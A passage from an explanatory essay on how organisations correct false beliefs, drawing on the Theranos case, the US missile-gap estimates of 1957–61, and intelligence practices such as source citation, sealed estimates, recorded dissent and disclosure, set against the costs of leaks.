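In January 2022 the jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three of them: the hedge fund, the DeVos family's company and Mosley. It acquitted her on the charges involving patients and could not agree on the charges involving three other investors. A judge sentenced her to just over eleven years in prison. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts.

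A federal appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025, along with an order to repay $452 million. The defendants had argued that former employees gave scientific opinions without meeting the rules for expert witnesses. The court agreed that this was true of some of one scientist's testimony, but found the other evidence strong enough that it did not matter.

Holmes said in her defence that she had believed in the technology. She may well have expected it to work eventually, and the verdict does not rule this out. But the Pfizer logo was put on a Theranos report deliberately, and an auditor who telephoned Pfizer would have discovered the deception. In RYAN, by contrast, an auditor who interviewed every KGB officer in London could have found that each had reported something that really happened. Many of the people who passed on Theranos's claims were nevertheless sincere, and Holmes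 needed them because directors, partners and journalists had a credibility that she lacked.

Outsiders could see one warning sign. In February 2015 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis pointed out in a medical journal that Theranos had published almost nothing that other scientists could check. The praise in newspapers and magazines therefore had almost no published research behind it. This did not prove that the machine failed, since a cautious company might also have published nothing.

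That year Carreyrou, then at *The Wall Street Journal*, received a tip from a doctor who blogged about laboratories. Rosendorff and Tyler Shultz became confidential sources. Theranos had made employees sign confidentiality agreements, and its lawyers now threatened several of them. Shultz refused to sign the statements the lawyers wanted, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs. Holmes also asked Murdoch, who owned the *Journal* and had more than $120 million in Theranos, to stop the article. He declined to interfere, and the article appeared in October 2015.

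Cheung had written to the federal agency that supervises medical laboratories a few weeks earlier. Gordievsky had no such agency to turn to, because no outside body in Moscow could demand to see the evidence for RYAN. American inspectors had the legal right to enter the Theranos laboratory and read its records, regardless of what the company called a trade secret. They found problems serious enough to put patients in immediate danger. In 2016 Theranos cancelled every 2014 and 2015 result from its own devices.

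## What has corrected such beliefs, and what has failed to

For about four years, many American officials, politicians and journalists believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. In 1960 the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 200 launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had four. The US intelligence agencies corrected themselves that summer. Most of their estimates are now public, so outsiders can trace what changed the agencies' minds and which earlier efforts did not.

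### The missile gap

The missile gap scare began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. That December, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

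The agencies had used the same number before. At a panel recorded in JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled an earlier estimate that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers by 1961. That estimate rested partly on a 1955 Moscow air show, where the Soviets flew the same few bombers past repeatedly and foreign officers counted them again each time. CIA economists later showed that Soviet factories could not be making so many. Most analysts still assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, so they concluded that it must be building missiles instead.

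The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated this as fact. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that when his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. The historian John Prados told the panel that an American army officer with access to the secret estimates was spying for Moscow, so Khrushchev may have known how well the exaggeration was working.

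In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) explain the analysts' main technical mistake. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, which usually means a country intends to deploy it. But the rocket was enormous and used fuel that could not stay in it for long. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model.

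| When the agencies made the estimate | Main or CIA figure for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | Low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |
| Later analysis | 4 | | |

The August 1960 figures in the table come from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Each service's figure favoured its own budget. A large Soviet missile force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force operated, and the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. The Army and Navy figures were much closer to the truth, but a reader in 1960 who discounted the Air Force's figure as self-interested would have had the same reason to discount theirs.

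### Learning from what was missing

The agencies did learn something from missing evidence before 1961. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts predicted 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. Only 15 had taken place when the panel met again in August, so it concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The agencies then gave up their belief in a crash effort. The shortfall counted as evidence because the panel had predicted a number of tests in advance.

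The estimators learned much less from the failure to find launch sites. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a draft of February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so poor that his staff would rather "pass over it completely" and give no numbers. They gave numbers because the threat was too important to leave out. They also decided that the lack of firm evidence did not mean that no missiles had been deployed. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the Army objected that much of the evidence was negative and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

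As with the inspections in Iraq, finding no sites should have counted for more the more thoroughly the Americans could search. Suppose an analyst in 1960 was 80% sure that the Soviets had a large programme, and thought his sources had a 40% chance of missing every site if it existed. Finding none should have lowered his confidence to 62%. If his sources had only a 5% chance of missing them all, it should have fallen to 17%.

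For years the Americans could not search thoroughly for Soviet launch sites. According to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, President Eisenhower stopped U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because Moscow had complained. After he allowed them again, the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960 that was on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, and the flights over the country ended for good.

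Satellites replaced the U-2 flights. In August 1960 a CORONA satellite returned the programme's first usable film. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for the Americans and the British, also reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. His report alone did not settle the question, but it made analysts more willing to believe that the Soviet missile force was small.

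By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the territory where launch sites were most likely. Many of the suspected places had no launch sites, and the agencies found two probable sites in places that were not on their list. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers and predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The actual number in 1963 was 91.

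The Air Force still put the number at about 50. A longer text of the estimate, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), gives the Air Force's reasons, one of which was that Soviet foreign policy was too aggressive for a country with few missiles. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the Iraqi minister, made a similar inference forty years later when he took American threats as a sign that the Americans had proof. Both inferences fail if the other side is bluffing or mistaken.

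### Why the public heard later

In January 1961, in his *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union*, Eisenhower said that the missile gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction. He gave no evidence. The best evidence came from secret satellites, and his own agencies were still forecasting 400 Soviet launchers by 1963. The public also had a recent reason to doubt such assurances. When the U-2 came down in May 1960, his government said it was a weather research plane that had strayed off course, until Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot.

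John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular story that nobody briefed him on it until he was president. But the briefings could not have settled the matter, because the agencies disagreed. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no gap. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the White House delaying its regular press briefing by an hour and a half while officials decided what to say. In *The President's News Conference* of 8 February 1961, Kennedy said that no study had been completed, so it was too early to judge.

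McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March they had concluded that the missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off", because the United States was ahead. He may have misremembered the dates, since the CIA was still estimating 50 to 100 Soviet launchers in May. Either way, the government made no full public statement until October, although a newspaper columnist published the main finding of the September estimate four days after its date.

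On 21 October Gilpatric said in a speech, excerpted in Time's *Our Real Strength*, that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. He listed American weapons, including 600 heavy bombers, but did not mention satellites. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he said the administration had wanted to warn Moscow during a crisis over Berlin and to win over America's allies, but he did not name informing the American public as an aim.

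The government also briefed its NATO allies in detail. According to a letter held by the National Library of Medicine, apparently from someone involved, the government knew that Soviet agents had penetrated some of those allied governments. Khrushchev would find it harder to dismiss the facts in a report from his own spies than in a speech.

### Sharing evidence along with conclusions

The agencies issued the September 1961 estimate with its evidence so that readers could judge the evidence's quantity and quality. American intelligence now has standing rules for this, in two directives that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, to separate what sources reported from what the analysts assume, and to express uncertainty in fixed terms ("likely", for example, means 55% to 80%). Directive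 206 requires finished analysis to cite its sources, much as a scholarly article does in endnotes.

A reader who can see that four reports cite the same source can count them as one. A note of the shared source would have stopped the budget officer from counting the hangar story four times. The requirement to separate assumptions from reports addresses the "layering" in the Iraq estimates.

Outsiders cannot easily test whether the directives have reduced mistakes, since most of the analysis is secret. In one experiment, Marcoci and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can reliably tell if a report meets the standards. Fifteen trained raters used criteria from Directive 203 to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters disagreed badly, but the average scores of groups were reliable, so a single supervisor's approval may be weak evidence that a report meets the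 standards.

The rules also cover only finished analysis, so claims passed on in conversation carry no citation, and two citations may still describe one informant in different ways. Agencies could give each informant a fixed code number and use it in every report, which would let readers spot repetition without learning a name. But a spy inside the agency who collected all the reports under one number might be able to identify the informant by working out who had attended every meeting they described.

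### Collecting judgements before people hear one another

In the radar example, a group of officials who decide in turn and see only each other's decisions settles on the right answer 75% of the time. Suppose instead that the first few seal their verdicts in envelopes, and the ministry opens them all together before anyone else decides.

| Officials who give sealed verdicts | Chance that the group settles on the right answer |
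|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 9 | 91% |
| 21 | 98% |

The officials have the same tests as before, but each sealed verdict now reveals the result of one test. Daniel Sgroi studied this idea in *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (2002), where a firm or a government chooses how many customers must decide first, without seeing one another's choices. He calls them guinea pigs because they give up the chance to learn from others. A ministry can avoid most of that loss by asking for sealed estimates first and letting officials revise them before anybody acts.

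Sharing some early opinions can be better than hiding them all. *Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2025) models customers who review a product and care about the customers after them. If buyers lose interest, nobody tries the product and no more evidence arrives. In the model, reviewers do best to report very good and very bad experiences truthfully but not to distinguish between middling ones.

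When people have to speak in turn, a common rule is to start with the most junior. British courts martial traditionally asked the lowest-ranking officer for a verdict first. The radar example supports the rule, because the group does better when its first official is slightly worse informed than the rest. But junior staff may still say what they think their boss wants to hear. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) found that when speakers care about seeming well informed, putting the least expert first is not always best. A written note protects a junior official better than speaking early does, particularly if the chairman reads the notes out without names.

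The notes should contain facts as well as verdicts, since the hidden-profile groups did far better when they exchanged facts before preferences.

### Giving one reviewer access to everything

In early 1960 the Air Force had a long list of suspected Soviet launch sites that it did not share with the other agencies. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered all the agencies to re-examine the evidence together, and each member of the new working groups had to disclose what his own agency held. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand the list from his own service.

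By April the group had gone through about 95 locations. It rated only the known test range as confirmed and none as probable. It rated four as possible, twelve as undetermined and nearly 80 as doubtful or negative. The group counted the places where somebody had looked and found nothing, which officials with a hundred empty compartments could not do.

It did not end the dispute. In the August 1960 estimate the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700, while the CIA's stayed at 400. A reviewer can pool only the evidence an organisation already has, and at that time there were no pictures of most of the places where missiles might be. AARO, by contrast, had full access to American special programmes but could not show outsiders what it had seen.

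A reviewer is more useful if the people who doubt the result help choose the reviewer and know in advance what will be published. Like the trusted person with access to all 100 compartments, the reviewer would be an obvious target for foreign recruiters.

### Recording dissent

The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which kept the Army's objection about negative evidence on record, where analysts could return to it when the photographs came in. A footnote can preserve private evidence that a cascade would hide, if it gives reasons as well as a different number.

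But footnotes did not help readers choose between the agencies. According to the Arms Control Association, Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him. A politician with three official forecasts can quote whichever he likes. The recorded dissents on Iraq in 2002 had little influence either.

An agency could make dissent more useful by asking dissenters what would change their minds. In 1960 the Army and the Air Force could each have written down how many launch sites they expected to see once cameras had covered half of the likely area. The 1961 pictures would then have tested both services, as the 15 Soviet missile tests had tested the expert panel.

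### Assigned critics and structured methods

Some organisations assign people to disagree when nobody does. After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing view. It still had such a unit when Hamas launched its surprise attack in October 2023. One failure is little evidence of how often these units help, but it shows that commanders can remain sure of themselves despite having an official critic.

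Experimental evidence on devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to attack a proposal, is mixed. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that it led to better decisions than relying on one expert's recommendation. That is a low standard, because the people without a critic heard only one side. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than people who faced someone playing the role. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) similarly found that real disagreement did more than assigned disagreement to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their preference.

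A colleague who is required to object will do so whether or not the plan is sound, so her objection has a likelihood ratio of one and the group can learn only from her arguments. Someone who objects at some risk to herself probably has evidence. An organisation that wants to know what its members think may do better to find someone who already disagrees and ask her to speak than to require someone to object.

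Analysts also use checklists and tables meant to discipline their reasoning. One of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, has them list explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then favour the explanation that the fewest items contradict. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested it on intelligence analysts and found that those who had just learned and used the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. The average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts.

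The table also does not protect against circular reporting. An analyst who gave each of the four versions of the hangar story its own row would have four items against the explanation "there is no project", all from one contractor. Averaging has a similar weakness, because it works best when people's errors are independent. If every analyst has heard the contractor's story, the average of their estimates will reflect it.

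### Why denials persuade few people

Governments often deny false rumours. If they would also deny a true one, the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should change almost nobody's mind. An official policy of saying nothing about real programmes makes silence uninformative, but it also makes a flat "no" suspicious, because listeners wonder why officials broke their rule.

The probabilities below are invented to show why some kinds of statement are stronger than others. In each row the listener starts out 50% sure that a secret programme exists.

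| What the listener learns | Chance of this if the programme exists | Chance of this if it does not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A press office denies it | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| A named official denies it in a signed statement and could face prosecution for lying | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| A reviewer with full access reports finding nothing | 50% | 95% | 34% |
| Officials explain what the listener personally saw, and produce the documents | 5% | 60% | 8% |

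The last kind of disclosure works because it explains the evidence the listener has. Robert Salas, the missile officer who saw his ten missiles go offline, would learn little from a denial that aliens exist. The test records for the device that apparently caused the failure would give him another explanation. Similarly, the Air Force could write to every officer who received the fake Yankee Blue briefing, tell them it was false and release them from their promise of silence. Each officer could then check the letter by comparing notes with the others.

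The US government did something like this for its allies in October 1962, when it found Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, ambassadors were to visit the leaders of the main allied countries before Kennedy's speech and give them copies of the aerial photographs. In London, Paris, Bonn and Ottawa, a CIA officer would also come to answer questions. The leaders could look at the evidence and ask what else might explain it.

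Disclosure corrects mistakes best when it goes to people who have the skill to find a fault and nothing to lose by reporting it. The forged Niger documents went to independent experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency in February 2003, and the agency exposed them within weeks. By contrast, when Colin Powell showed the United Nations satellite photographs of Iraq, the pictures could mislead his audience, who had to rely on American analysts to tell them what a truck near a bunker meant.

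### What openness costs

After the attacks of 2001, American agencies gave each other access to more of their information, because compartments had kept them from combining what they knew about the hijackers. The State Department made its diplomatic cables available on a military network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 of those cables, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Some of the documents named local people who had helped American troops. The State Department responded by cutting the network's access to its cable database, so officials who had used the cables properly lost access too.

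Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had access to secret documents because he maintained computer systems. He posted some of them, many about the war in Ukraine, to an online chat group, and they became widely known in April 2023. Air Force investigators found that his unit had encouraged computer maintenance staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Supervisors had noticed him taking notes and looking at material he did not need for his job, but did not report everything they knew. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

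The Manning and Teixeira leaks do not count against every form of sharing. Manning could search cables on countries unrelated to her job, and Teixeira heard intelligence that he needed only for motivation. A source note that lets an analyst recognise a repeated claim gives nobody that kind of access, and neither does a sealed estimate that a committee opens an hour later. The measures that would do most to correct a false belief, such as a reviewer's report or an explanation to witnesses, each concern a single question.

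The harm done by secrecy is harder to see than the harm done by a leak, because nobody prosecutes an agency for keeping a false belief alive. The belief in a missile gap helped to bring about a dozen American strategic weapons programmes at once, though the United States might have built many of the weapons anyway. The Air Force first asked for several thousand of the new Minuteman missiles, and Gilpatric and McNamara eventually recommended one thousand.

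The satellites that corrected the mistake stayed secret for much longer than the mistake lasted, and the government released the CORONA photographs only in 1995. In 1963 the agencies wrote a new estimate of Soviet strategic forces, which the State Department has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*. They limited its circulation, as the president wished, and told recipients not to reveal its existence to unauthorised people.
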